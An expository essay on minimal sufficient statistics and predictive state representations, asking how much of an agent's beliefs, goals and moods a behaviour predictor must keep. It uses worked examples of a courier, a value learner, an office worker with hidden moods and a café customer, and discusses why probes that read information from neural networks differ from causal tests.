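# Minimal sufficient statistics of an agent's behaviour and models of its internal states

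## Sufficient statistics and the question of what a predictor keeps

A predictor of behaviour takes a record of what an agent has observed and done, and returns probabilities for what the agent will do next. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. The predictor may be a longtime colleague, a table of frequencies or a neural network trained on millions of recorded choices. Any predictor benefits from storing less than the whole record, because records keep growing and most of their contents make no difference to the next action.

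A predictor that forecasts someone's actions as well as the record allows, while storing as little as possible, may leave out some of what that person wants and believes. Wants and beliefs produce actions, but a good forecast needs only what makes a difference to the coming actions, and a given goal or belief may make none. Two different states of mind may lead to exactly the same conduct, and a goal that shaped yesterday's actions may have no bearing on tomorrow's. Working out how much the predictor can leave out requires an exact account of what a summary keeps and what it discards. Statisticians developed one in the last century, and coins are the easiest example to start with.

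### What a summary of coin tosses keeps

Someone tosses a bent coin ten times and writes down the results in order. The coin has a fixed probability of landing heads, which nobody can observe directly. Statisticians call a fixed, unknown quantity like this a parameter, and they call anything calculated from the results a statistic. The proportion of heads is a statistic, and so is the length of the longest run of tails. Both terms come from *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (Fisher, 1922). Hand (2015) recounts in *From evidence to understanding* that earlier writers had used the same word for the true value and its estimate, and that Fisher wanted to end the confusion.

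Fisher saw the purpose of statistical methods as reducing data by replacing a mass of figures with a few numbers that hold "as much as possible, ideally the whole, of the relevant information". A statistic that achieves this ideal is sufficient. Once we know its value, no other statistic calculated from the same sample adds information about the parameter.

The number of heads is sufficient for p, the probability of heads. Any particular sequence of four tosses with two heads has probability p²(1−p)², and there are six such sequences. So, given that two of the four tosses landed heads, each of the six has probability 1/6, whatever the value of p. Someone who knows there were two heads therefore learns nothing more about the coin from hearing that they came on the first and last toss. Random's *Sufficient, Complete, and Ancillary Statistics*, part of an online statistics text, gives the same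 proof for any number of tosses.

Sufficiency alone does not make a summary short. The complete record is sufficient, and a sufficient statistic remains sufficient when any other statistic is attached to it (*Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property*, 2003). In *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, Lehmann and Scheffé (1950) therefore asked for the sufficient statistic that reduces the data furthest. They called a sufficient statistic minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic, so anyone who has a sufficient statistic can work out the minimal one without going back to the data. For example, someone who wrote down the number of heads in the first five tosses and the number in the last five can add the two, but the separate numbers can't be recovered from their sum, so the pair contains superfluous information.

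The total number of heads contains no unnecessary information. Take two records of the same length, one with y heads and one with z. The ratio of their probabilities is (p/(1−p)) raised to the power y−z, which is the same for every p only if y equals z. Two records with different totals therefore give different evidence about p, and a sufficient statistic must assign them different values. The 1,024 possible records of ten tosses fall into eleven groups, one for each possible number of heads, and the minimal sufficient statistic gives the group. The number of heads and the proportion of heads sort the records into the same groups, and Lehmann and Scheffé count such statistics as equivalent.

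### From parameters to predictions

Fisher defined sufficiency for estimating a parameter, but a predictor has to forecast the future. Cosma Shalizi's online note *Sufficient Statistics* therefore distinguishes parametric from predictive sufficiency. A statistic is predictively sufficient if one can forecast from it as well as from the whole past.

For the coin, a summary that is enough for learning about p is also enough for predicting future tosses, because the same hidden cause, p, governs both past and future tosses. If every value of p was equally likely beforehand, then after y heads in n tosses the next toss lands heads with probability (y+1)/(n+2). Seven heads in ten tosses give a probability of two thirds, whatever their order. For agents, learning about the hidden cause and predicting behaviour are less closely linked, and quantifying the difference requires a measure of how much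 information one variable carries about another.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, give the standard definitions. The entropy of a variable X measures the uncertainty about its value in bits:

Ent(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

It is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions one needs to find out the value. A fair toss has an entropy of one bit, a toss of a coin that lands heads three times in four has about 0.81, and a toss of a two-headed coin has none. Write Ent(X|Y) for the average uncertainty about X that remains once one knows Y. The mutual information between the two is then the average reduction in uncertainty:

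I(X;Y) = Ent(X) − Ent(X|Y)

Mutual information is never negative, is zero when the variables are independent, and is symmetric, so X provides as much information about Y as Y does about X. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) is the reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y when Z is already known.

### The agent, its history and its internal state

H is the agent's history, the record of its past observations and actions. T is a statistic that the predictor computes from H. F is the agent's future actions. M is the agent's internal state, meaning the beliefs, goals, values and moods that help to produce its actions.

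If the agent will receive new observations, F has to cover its responses to them. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a channel that turns observations into actions, and compares histories by the action probabilities that follow each one under every possible sequence of future observations.

The statistic T is sufficient for predicting F when

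I(H;F|T) = 0,

that is, when the history has nothing to add for someone who holds T. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, use this definition and note an equivalent one, I(T;F) = I(H;F). No summary can do better than that, since calculation cannot add information that the record lacks. Shalizi and Crutchfield call their version of this limit the Old Country Lemma: one would like to leave as much of the past behind as possible, yet no summary ever predicts better than the whole of it.

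The minimal sufficient statistic is the forecast itself, meaning the full set of probabilities for F. Wang and Dai (2026) prove this in two steps in *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation*. First, someone who has the forecast learns nothing more about F from the history, so the forecast is sufficient. Second, if T is any other sufficient statistic, the forecast made from T equals the forecast made from H, so the forecast can be calculated from T. It is therefore a function of every sufficient statistic, as Lehmann and Scheffé require. In practice, two histories belong in the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for F. Rosas and colleagues add that this statistic has the lowest entropy of all sufficient statistics, so it takes the least space to store.

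The internal state M appears nowhere in these definitions. The predictor has no access to it. T summarises the history, and whatever T holds about the agent's mind got there by way of what the agent observed and did. How much of it got there, and how much went missing on the way, follows from a simple identity:

I(M;H) = I(M;T) + I(M;H|T)

Because T is a function of H, H and T together contain as much information about M as H does alone. That information is the sum of what T provides and what H adds once T is known.

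The left-hand side, I(M;H), is the information that the agent's behaviour and circumstances so far give about its internal state. I(M;T) is the part of this information that the statistic keeps, and I(M;H|T) is the part it drops. When I(M;H|T) is zero for some mental variable, the statistic gives as much information about that variable as the full history does, and the variable is retained. A retained variable can still be uncertain. If the history makes it 90% likely that a person is looking for a new job, a statistic that retains this goal also makes it 90% likely. The equation does not include Ent(M|H), the uncertainty about the internal state that remains given the full history, which no predictor that works from the history can remove.

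The condition for sufficiency, I(F;H|T) = 0, has the same form as the condition for retention, I(M;H|T) = 0, except that the future F takes the place of the mind M. In the coin example, with the bias as M, the number of heads satisfies both conditions. In general, though, sufficiency does not imply retention. For example, a statistic can be sufficient for predicting an agent's future behaviour while discarding information about a goal the agent has already achieved.

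A courier collects a parcel from the north or the south depot and takes it to house A or house B. The two depots are equally likely, as are the two houses, and the choice of depot is independent of the choice of house. An onlooker has watched her call at the depot and then turn into one of two streets, each with only one of the houses on it, and must now predict which door she will ring at. Let M be the pair of goals that guided her, a depot and a house, and let H be the history the onlooker has seen. Both goals can be read from the history, so I(M;H) is two bits. The door depends only on the turn, so the minimal sufficient statistic T is the turn, which predicts the door with certainty. T keeps the house, so I(M;T) is one bit. It drops the depot, so I(M;H|T) is also one bit, even though the depot goal guided her earlier actions and can be read from the history with certainty.

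If she could have reason to go back to the same depot tomorrow, and F includes tomorrow's trips, the statistic has to keep the depot after all. As Wang and Dai insist, a statistic is always minimal for a chosen target. This does not narrow the gap between the two conditions.

Suppose instead that three quarters of the parcels from the north depot go to house A, and three quarters of those from the south depot go to house B. The turn still determines the door, so it is still the minimal sufficient statistic. But someone who knew only the turn could now guess the depot correctly three times in four. The statistic keeps about 0.19 of the one bit of information that the history contains about the depot, even though the depot matters no more to the forecast than it did before.

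### Three things that "keeping a goal" can mean

If the predictor is a neural network, the claim that it "keeps track of the courier's goal" might mean three separate things: that one can compute the goal from the statistic, that researchers can read the goal from the network's internal activity, or that the network uses the goal to make its forecast.

Whether a mental variable can be computed from the minimal sufficient statistic is a mathematical question that can often be answered on paper. If a network forecasts as well as the history allows, its internal activity is itself a sufficient statistic, so one can compute from it the minimal statistic and anything that statistic retains. The activity may or may not also contain what the minimal statistic drops, because accurate forecasting does not require a network to discard unnecessary information.

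To read a variable from a network, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the variable from the network's internal activity. A high score shows that the variable can be predicted from that activity, but the probe may score well for the wrong reason. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) explains that a probe for grammatical categories can succeed by picking up the identity of individual words, which correlates with grammar. Similarly, a probe could score 75% on the courier's depot from the turn alone. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a sufficiently flexible probe can even score well by exploiting noise when the information is absent. Low scores are ambiguous too. Wang and Dai distinguish three cases. The information may never reach the receiver, it may arrive in a form that the receiver's type of model cannot exploit, or that type of model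 may be able to exploit it but the particular trained model does not. A probe can fail in any of these ways, and only the first would mean that the network lacks the variable.

Testing whether a network uses the information a probe reads requires altering the network's activity and checking whether its output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a language model instructed to answer factual questions deceptively and a probe that reads truth from its activity. They broke the activity down into many features and ranked these by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Only twelve features were in the top hundred of both rankings. Deleting features from this overlap flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting the same number of features flipped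 6% if they ranked high only for the probe, and 1% if they were chosen at random. When they repeated the test over five random seeds, the gap between overlapping and probe-only features was narrower, at about 10.5% against 5.9%. These results concern one probe on one model, but most of the features that the probe weighted heavily had little effect on the answers.

Other models show the same split. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in one of four language models, Qwen3 14B, a concept's category was often readable, but the directions that encoded it only weakly affected the model's word predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the activity that correspond to the objects, yet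 swapping those parts had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them flipped the answer, though probes could read little of the count there.

So even if a probe reads the courier's depot from a network with perfect accuracy, the minimal sufficient statistic may omit the depot, and the network's forecast may not depend on it. A direct test is to change the depot in the record from north to south, keep the turn the same, and run the network again. A network that forecasts perfectly will make the same prediction about the door, even if the probe clearly detects the change.

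## States of mind that lead to the same behaviour

The courier's depot drops out of the statistic because that goal no longer affects what the courier does. A predictor may also leave out parts of a mind that still affect behaviour. Two people can hold different beliefs, or rate their options higher or lower, and still respond in the same way to everything that might happen to them. Which of these mental differences the statistic omits depends on what counts as responding in the same way.

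### The agent as a channel

Baltieri and colleagues distinguish three things to predict when an agent and its environment interact. The environment channel gives the probability of each sequence of observations for any sequence of actions. The agent channel gives the probability of each sequence of actions for any sequence of observations. The joint process gives the probability of each combined sequence of actions and observations. Predicting behaviour requires the agent channel, which takes observations as given and doesn't specify how likely they are.

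The word "channel" comes from communication theory, where it means a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs for every possible input. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, study channels with memory, whose next output may depend on all past inputs and outputs but not on future inputs.

Two histories h and h′ are equivalent for the agent channel if

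Pr(future actions | future observations, h) = Pr(future actions | future observations, h′)

for every possible sequence of future observations. The condition does not mean that the agent foresees what it will observe, since each action still depends only on the observations up to that moment. It means that the predictor compares the two histories under every "what if". Equivalent histories form a class. Baltieri and colleagues use the name canonical agent model for the set of classes together with the probabilities of moving from one to another.

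The history has to include both observations and actions. In one of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples, an agent sees a 0 or a 1 at each step and alternates between copying it and reversing it. Neither the observations alone nor the actions alone show whether it will copy or reverse next, but a single observation paired with the action it produced does.

Two histories can lead to the same next action without being equivalent. Baltieri and colleagues describe a small controller with three memory modes, α, β and γ, whose actions and observations are all 0 or 1. In α it does 0 and moves to β. In β it does 1, then moves to γ if it observes a 1 and back to α if it observes a 0. In γ it does 1 and returns to α. The controller does 1 in both β and γ, but if it then observes a 1, its next action is 1 if it started in β and 0 if it started in γ. The agent channel has three classes, one for each mode.

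The controller's environment is harder to predict than the controller. The environment has a hidden state, 0 or 1, which the controller observes with some noise. Action 0 replaces the hidden state with a new coin toss, and action 1 leaves it unchanged. Someone who kept choosing action 1 could collect evidence about the hidden state indefinitely, passing through infinitely many degrees of belief, each with a different forecast of the next observation. The environment channel therefore has infinitely many classes. A predictor of the controller can ignore nearly all of this evidence because the controller ignores it too.

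A predictor that has the current class can discard the history, because, as Shalizi and Crutchfield show, the current class and the next event determine the next class. If two equivalent histories became inequivalent after the same event, their forecasts for longer futures would already have differed, so they would not have been equivalent. This matters even when there are few classes. Barnett and Crutchfield describe a channel with two classes that copies its input if the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, and answers at random if the number is odd. No fixed length of recent history is always enough to tell which class applies, but a predictor can keep track of the class by updating one bit at every step.

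The class is the minimal sufficient statistic because each class corresponds to a different forecast, and any sufficient statistic determines the forecast. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove this for processes without inputs, setting aside histories of probability zero. Their proof uses the fact that an average of different forecasts is more uncertain than those forecasts are on average, so a statistic that mixes classes predicts worse than the history does. Barnett and Crutchfield extend the theory to channels.

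The classes depend only on the agent, but the memory needed to store the current class also depends on the agent's environment. Barnett and Crutchfield consider a channel that outputs 1 only if the present input and the previous one are both 0, so its class is the last input. Storing the class requires one bit if the inputs are fair coin tosses, but none if every input is 1, because the class then never changes. Comparing histories only under observations that could actually occur may also merge some classes, as a later section explains.

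### The mind determines the class

Suppose an agent's internal state M determines the probabilities of its next action, and the current internal state, the action and the observation together determine the next internal state. Suppose also that the history determines the internal state, so M(h) denotes the agent's state of mind after history h.

Suppose that two histories h and h′ lead to the same state of mind, M(h) = M(h′). Then the next action has the same probabilities after both. If the same action and observation follow each history, the state of mind changes in the same way, so the two states are again equal. The same argument applies to every later action. The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the probabilities of sequences are also the same after both histories, and h and h′ belong to the same class.

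Histories with the same M therefore always have the same class, which means that there is a function g with

T(h) = g(M(h)).

Anyone who knew the agent's mind could work out the class without seeing the history, so the agent's mind is a sufficient statistic for its behaviour.

The proof does not run backwards. It shows that equal minds behave equally, and nothing in it prevents unequal minds from doing the same. If they do, g sends several states of mind to one class, and nobody can recover the state of mind from the class. The mind is then sufficient without being minimal. Because the history fixes M, the information that the statistic drops takes a simple form:

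I(M;H|T) = Ent(M|T).

This is the uncertainty about the agent's state of mind that remains for someone who knows the class. It is zero only if no class contains more than one state of mind that ever occurs.

An agent's mind usually contains more than is needed to determine its behaviour, and researchers use this to simplify planning around other agents. A planner considers many candidate models of another agent, each made up of a belief and a set of preferences, and the number of candidates multiplies as the other agent acts and observes. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, treat two models as behaviourally equivalent if they prescribe the same actions in response to the same observations. They prove that the planner can keep one model from each equivalent group, give it the group's total probability, and still find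 the same best plan for itself.

Zeng and Doshi's running example is a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. A player can open a door or listen for growls, which don't reliably indicate where the tiger is. Zeng and Doshi compare players who put the probability that the tiger is on the left at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5. All three begin by listening. If the growl comes from the right, the players at 0.01 and 0.05 open the left door, while the player at 0.5 listens again. The players at 0.01 and 0.05 follow the same plan throughout, even though one thinks the tiger is five times as likely to be on the left as the other does. Predicting a player's actions therefore requires the range that the player's belief falls into, but not the exact probability.

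Zeng and Doshi also try a coarser grouping, which puts together all models that prescribe the same action at the present step. All three players would then share a group. There can never be more groups than actions, but a player's current group and next observation no longer always determine its next group. Someone who knows only that a player is listening cannot work out what that player will do after a growl from the right, and has to assign probabilities to the possible next groups. In general, the planner's answer is therefore an approximation.

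If an agent's workings are known, one can find the classes by merging its internal states. Two states can be merged if they give the same action probabilities and, for every observation, have the same probability of leading to each merged group. Computer scientists call such a grouping a bisimulation. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging as far as possible always yields the minimal sufficient statistic if the states contain only information about the past. Their proof concerns models of environments, but it also applies to agents if one swaps actions and observations.

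### A learner with two options

A learner chooses again and again between left and right, and each choice either pays a reward of 1 or pays nothing. The learner stores a value for each option, Q-left and Q-right, which is roughly the reward it expects there. It chooses left with probability

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−3 × (Q-left − Q-right))).

This is the logistic function of three times the difference between the values. Equal values give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as left pulls ahead. After each choice, the value of the chosen option moves 30% of the way towards the reward r that the learner received:

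new Q = Q + 0.3 × (r − Q).

The predictor is given every choice and reward, as well as the rule and the starting values. These inputs determine both current values, which together make up the internal state M. Some of the networks described in later sections were trained on the choices of learners like this one.

One learner, the optimist, assigns a value of 0.5 to left and 0.4 to right. Another, the pessimist, assigns them 0.2 and 0.1. The difference is 0.1 in both cases, so each chooses left with probability 0.57. If each then chooses left and receives a reward, their later choices depend on whether the value of right fades by 30%, as if the learner were forgetting, or stays the same.

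| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Values at the start (left, right) | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.10 |
| Probability of choosing left | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Values after a rewarded left choice, if the unchosen value fades | 0.65, 0.28 | 0.44, 0.07 |
| Probability of choosing left | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Values after a rewarded left choice, if the unchosen value stays | 0.65, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.10 |
| Probability of choosing left | 0.68 | 0.73 |

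If the unchosen value fades, both differences become 0.37, and this is no accident of the numbers. Write D for Q-left minus Q-right. Every choice multiplies both values by 0.7 and then adds 0.3 × r to the chosen one, so

new D = 0.7 × D + 0.3 × r after a left choice,

new D = 0.7 × D − 0.3 × r after a right choice.

The new difference D depends only on the old difference, the choice and the reward. If two learners have the same D, their values therefore stay equal as long as they make the same choices and receive the same rewards, and no experiment with these two options can tell them apart. Learners with different values of D differ in how likely they are to choose left next. Two learners therefore belong to the same class exactly when they have the same D.

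The predictor stores only this number and drops how good the learner thinks its options are overall, although the learner does carry that information. The optimist's two values add up to 0.9 and the pessimist's to 0.3. If both go through the same choices and rewards, the gap of 0.6 shrinks by 30% at every step but never closes, so the optimist always rates its options higher in total, though this never affects its choices.

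The statistic D still carries some information about this optimism. The values are never negative, so their sum is at least as large as the difference between them. The sum also stays below 1 if it starts there, because each step multiplies it by 0.7 and adds at most 0.3. If D is 0.8, the sum must therefore lie between 0.8 and 1, but if D is zero, it could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. A probe could use D to estimate the learner's optimism, just as it could use the courier's turn to guess her depot.

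If the unchosen option's value is not updated, the predictor needs both values. A rewarded left choice now raises D by 0.3 × (1 − Q-left), which is a larger step for the pessimist, who expected less. D becomes 0.25 for the optimist and 0.34 for the pessimist, so they no longer have the same probability of choosing left. This gap can grow. After a long run of rewarded left choices, Q-left is close to 1 for both learners, while Q-right is still 0.4 for the optimist and 0.1 for the pessimist. The optimist then chooses left with a probability of about 0.86, and the pessimist with a probability of about 0.94.

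In this version one can even calculate the values from the forecasts. The probability of choosing left now gives D. The probability of choosing left after one more rewarded left choice gives the new D, and then

Q-left = 1 − (new D − D) / 0.3.

The step is 0.15 for the optimist, which gives 0.5, and 0.24 for the pessimist, which gives 0.2. Subtracting D from Q-left gives Q-right. Each state of mind is the only member of its class, so any predictor that forecasts this learner perfectly must hold both Q-left and Q-right in some form.

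Whether a perfect predictor has to track how much a learner expects from its options therefore depends on a detail of how the learner forgets. The match also has to be exact. If the unchosen value faded by 25% instead of 30%, the optimist would choose left with probability 0.741 after the rewarded choice and the pessimist with probability 0.749. A perfect predictor would again have to keep both values, even though these probabilities differ by less than one percentage point, because a sufficient statistic must preserve every distinction that affects behaviour, however slightly.

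### Private randomness

The proof that the internal state determines the class assumed that the history determines the internal state. The learner meets this condition even though it chooses at random, because the history includes its choices and its values then change by a fixed rule. The condition fails if chance alters the internal state without leaving a trace in the history.

A hypothetical office worker either keeps working or takes a break in each quarter-hour. She has two moods, settled and restless. When settled, she always keeps working, but with probability one half she becomes restless by the end of the quarter-hour. When restless, she takes a break with probability one half, which settles her, and otherwise she keeps working and stays restless. Nothing she observes affects her mood or behaviour.

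The predictor sees the breaks but not the moods. Let b be the probability it gives to her being restless. She carries on with probability 1 − b/2. The probability that she carries on and ends up restless is (1 − b)/2 + b/2, which is always one half. So if she does carry on, the new probability is

new b = (1/2) / (1 − b/2) = 1 / (2 − b).

Straight after a break she is certainly settled, so b is 0. After n quarter-hours of work b is n/(n+1), so it rises to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The probability that she takes a break next is b/2, which starts at 0, rises to 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8, and approaches 1/2. These forecasts all differ, so each value of n is a separate class, and her predictor must have infinitely many states even though she has only two moods.

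The worker's behaviour matches a standard test case called the Simple Nonunifilar Source. A model is unifilar if its present state and the next visible event determine its next state. The worker's moods break this rule because carrying on can leave her either settled or restless. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) reports that every unifilar model of this source needs infinitely many states. Even someone who knows the starting state and sees all the output cannot identify a unique path through the source's hidden states.

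The predictor's statistic can thus have more entropy than the state of mind it concerns. In the long run the worker is restless half the time, so her mood has an entropy of one bit. The count n has an entropy of about 2.71 bits but provides only about 0.36 bits of information about her mood. The mood still counts as retained, because the full history provides no more information about it than the count does. If the worker is aware of her mood, she can forecast her next break better than any predictor working from the record. This is consistent with the rule that no summary of the history beats the whole history, because her mood is not a summary of the history.

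*Divergent Predictive States* (2021) points out that even an infinitely long past may not reveal which hidden state a process is in. The process may still have a unique forecast, which averages over the hidden states that remain possible. *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022) distinguishes models that can generate a process from models that can predict it. A program with two moods and a random number generator can produce breaks with exactly the same statistical pattern as the worker's. To forecast a particular worker's next break, however, the program would have to track the probability of each mood. It would also have to do this if the agent observed something that the record omits, because a predictor can't tell the effect of an unrecorded phone call from that of a private coin toss.

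The proof can be repaired by replacing the agent's internal state with the predictor's probabilities for that state. Rosas and colleagues show that these probabilities update by Bayes' rule, so the current probabilities and the next event determine the next probabilities. By the earlier argument, two histories that give the same probabilities for every internal state give the same forecasts, now and later. The full set of probabilities over the agent's possible internal states is therefore always sufficient.

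The probabilities of an agent's possible states of mind are not always a minimal statistic for predicting its behaviour. Suppose a worker can be restless from hunger or from boredom, and both affect her breaks in the same way. Suppose also that the smell of food makes hunger the more likely cause without making restlessness more likely. Adding the smell to the record then changes the probabilities for her state of mind but not the forecast of her breaks. The minimal statistic includes the probability that she is restless but not the probability of each cause.

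Other agents can have even more classes. *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes* (2014) notes that a process with finitely many hidden states can have uncountably many classes, so they can't be numbered one by one with n, as the worker's can. One such process is mess3, which has three hidden states. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) describes an algorithm that recovered mess3's classes from data and needed only two coordinates to lay them out. Two are enough because the probabilities of the three hidden states add up to 1, so any two determine the third. A predictor can therefore represent infinitely many classes with a short list of numbers, provided that it stores the numbers precisely.

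A predictor that cannot distinguish every value of n may still lose very little accuracy. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* fitted models with one to five states to data from the Simple Nonunifilar Source, although it was clear in advance that none of them could be exactly right. For the office worker, five states could stand for n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and "4 or more". The predictor would be in the "4 or more" state a little under a fifth of the time, and would then give a single probability of a break where the exact probability lies between 40% and 50%.

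## Predictive state representations of an agent

The office worker's predictor kept track of the probability that she was restless. To do that, it had to know that she has two moods and how each affects her. It could have made the same forecasts with no notion of moods at all. Let x be the probability that she takes a break next. The probability that she works for a quarter-hour and then takes a break is 1/4 if she is settled, and also 1/4 if she is restless. Dividing by 1 − x, the probability that she works, gives the probability of a break once she has worked:

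new x = (1/4) / (1 − x).

After a break, x returns to 0. The rule then produces 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, the same forecasts as tracking her moods did. An onlooker could find the 1/4 by counting how often "work, then break" occurs in a long record, without suspecting that she has moods.

In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed describing the state of any system in this way, by the probabilities of what it might do, and called such a description a predictive state representation. It doesn't refer to hidden causes, but it may still contain everything the history reveals about them. It does for the office worker, since the probability that she is restless is 2x. For other agents, the description leaves out part of the mind, and we can use linear algebra to determine which part.

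### Core tests

Modellers usually predicted an environment either by assuming a set of hidden states, which works well only if the assumptions are good, or by using a window of recent events, which leaves out everything older. Littman and colleagues proposed another way to predict environments and illustrated it with a small puzzle. A counter is hidden on a row of five squares. The action "float" moves it one square left or right at random, except that it stays put if it would leave the row. The action "reset" moves it to the rightmost square. The user sees a 1 after a reset if the counter was already on the rightmost square, and a 0 otherwise.

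A test for an environment is a sequence of actions together with a sequence of observations, and its probability is the chance of getting those observations if one takes those actions. The test "reset and see a 1" has probability 1 straight after a reset, 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and its probability keeps falling towards 0.2. A fixed-length window of recent actions and observations cannot give these probabilities exactly, because a long enough run of floats fills the window and it no longer shows how long ago the last reset was.

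Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, arrange all such probabilities in an infinite matrix, with a row for every possible history and a column for every possible test. Each entry is the probability of the test after the history. They regard this matrix as the system itself, and a model as anything that can generate it. Two histories belong to the same class, in the sense of the previous section, when their rows are identical.

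Even if infinitely many rows differ, the matrix may have a simple structure. Sometimes one column is a weighted sum of others, with the same weights in every row. The rank of the matrix is the size of the largest set of columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the rest. If the rank is a finite number k, one can choose k such columns, and Singh and colleagues call the tests that head them core tests. The probability of any other test t after history h is then

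P(t|h) = m₁ × P(q₁|h) + … + mₖ × P(qₖ|h),

where q₁ to qₖ are the core tests and the weights m₁ to mₖ depend on t but not on h. The k probabilities of the core tests are therefore a sufficient statistic.

For the office worker, "work" and "break" can serve as core tests. The probability of "work, then break" is always 1/4, which equals a quarter of the probability of "work" plus a quarter of the probability of "break". Her matrix has infinitely many different rows, one for each number of quarter-hours since her last break, but its rank is two.

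The update after each step uses nothing except tests. Suppose that the history is h and that the event e now happens, where e is one action together with one observation. The new probability of a core test q is

P(q|h, e) = P(e, then q|h) / P(e|h).

The event e and "e, then q" are both tests, so both probabilities on the right are weighted sums of the k numbers already stored. The predictor replaces these numbers with k new ones and can then discard the event.

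The puzzle with the five squares has rank five, so a predictor that uses only weighted sums has to store five probabilities. Littman and colleagues found that two are enough if the predictor can use other functions. The sequence of probabilities is 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375 and so on, with each value after the first occurring twice. Any two successive values show how far along the sequence the system is, and so determine the rest. Singh and colleagues cite a rotating register of bits, of which only the leftmost is visible. With ten bits, it needs 1,024 core tests if forecasts have to be weighted sums, but only 11 otherwise. A neural network can compute functions other than weighted sums, so it may store fewer numbers than the rank. The shorter list still determines all the forecasts, so it contains no less information about the system.

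### Putting the tests to the agent

To predict an agent, we swap the roles of actions and observations. Baltieri and colleagues define a test for an agent as a sequence of observations and a sequence of actions, where the aim is to find the probability of the actions given the observations. For example, if a woman hears the phone and then a knock, how likely is she to answer the phone and then ignore the door? They call the resulting model an action-predictive state representation.

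The exchange has a precedent in research on planning for teams. In *Planning in Decentralized POMDPs with Predictive Policy Representations*, Boularias and Chaib-draa used tests to describe policies, the rules by which agents choose actions. They argued that such a description could take less space than a decision tree or a controller with a fixed set of memory states.

The core tests for an agent may have to involve different observations. For example, a receptionist may be short of patience, short of time or neither. Asked for a favour, he refuses only if he is short of patience. Invited to chat, he refuses only if he is short of time. After either question, his condition is drawn afresh. Tests that begin with a favour cannot distinguish a shortage of time from neither, and tests that begin with a chat cannot distinguish a shortage of patience from neither. Longer tests do not help, because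 the second question meets a new condition. A predictor therefore needs to know how he would respond to each question, although he faces only one at a time. The example adapts a system that Singh and colleagues built to show that tests sharing a single input sequence can be inadequate, however long the sequence is.

### When the internal state can be recovered

Suppose that an agent has n possible internal states. Write b for the list of their probabilities given the history. Write U for a table with one row for each internal state and one column for each test, in which each entry is the probability that an agent in that state passes that test. The forecast for a test is the average of its column, weighted by b. The predictive state is therefore the product

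bU.

Every row of the matrix of histories and tests has this form, so each is a weighted sum of the n rows of U. Singh and colleagues conclude that the rank cannot exceed n, so a predictor never needs more core tests than the agent has internal states.

The distribution b can be recovered from bU exactly when the rows of U are linearly independent, meaning that no internal state's row is a weighted sum of the others. If two different distributions b and b′ gave the same forecasts, their difference d = b − b′ would satisfy dU = 0. The rows, weighted by the entries of d, would then sum to zero even though d is not zero, which linear independence rules out.

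If the rows are dependent, some list of weights d, not all zero, satisfies dU = 0. For any fixed sequence of observations, the probabilities of all action sequences add up to 1 in every row, so the weights in d must add up to 0. If a distribution b gives every internal state some probability, adding a small multiple of d to b produces another distribution with exactly the same forecasts. Two distributions whose difference U maps to zero therefore cannot be told apart by their forecasts.

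A café customer provides an example. She orders tea or coffee every day and is in one of three internal states, which never changes. In the first she always picks tea, in the second she always picks coffee, and in the third she tosses a fair coin each time. Three tests give this table:

| Internal state | "Tea" | "Coffee" | "Tea, then tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks tea | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always picks coffee | 0 | 1 | 0 |
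| Tosses a coin each time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

A predictor that assigns probability 1/2 to a fixed tea habit and 1/2 to a fixed coffee habit gives tea a probability of 1/2, as does a predictor that is certain she tosses a coin. If U contained only the first two columns, the third row would be the average of the other two, and the predictive state could not distinguish an even mixture of habits from a coin. The third column distinguishes them because the mixture gives "tea, then tea" a probability of 1/2, since a first tea shows that the habit is tea, while the coin gives it 1/4.

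With all three columns the rows are independent, and one can calculate each part of b from the forecasts:

P(coin) = 4 × [P(tea) − P(tea, then tea)],

P(always tea) = 2 × P(tea, then tea) − P(tea).

The coffee habit has the remaining probability. Suppose all three states are equally likely at the start. The probability of tea is then 1/2, and that of "tea, then tea" is 5/12. If she orders tea, the update rule raises the probability that her next order is tea to (5/12)/(1/2) = 5/6.

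To update the other forecast, the predictor needs the probability of three teas in a row. This is 1.5 times the probability of two minus 0.5 times the probability of one, or 3/8. Dividing by 1/2 gives 3/4 as the new probability of "tea, then tea". The formulas then convert 5/6 and 3/4 into probabilities of 1/3 for the coin and 2/3 for the tea habit, the same as Bayes' rule gives. The predictor has calculated only with orders, but its forecasts determine the full distribution over her internal states.

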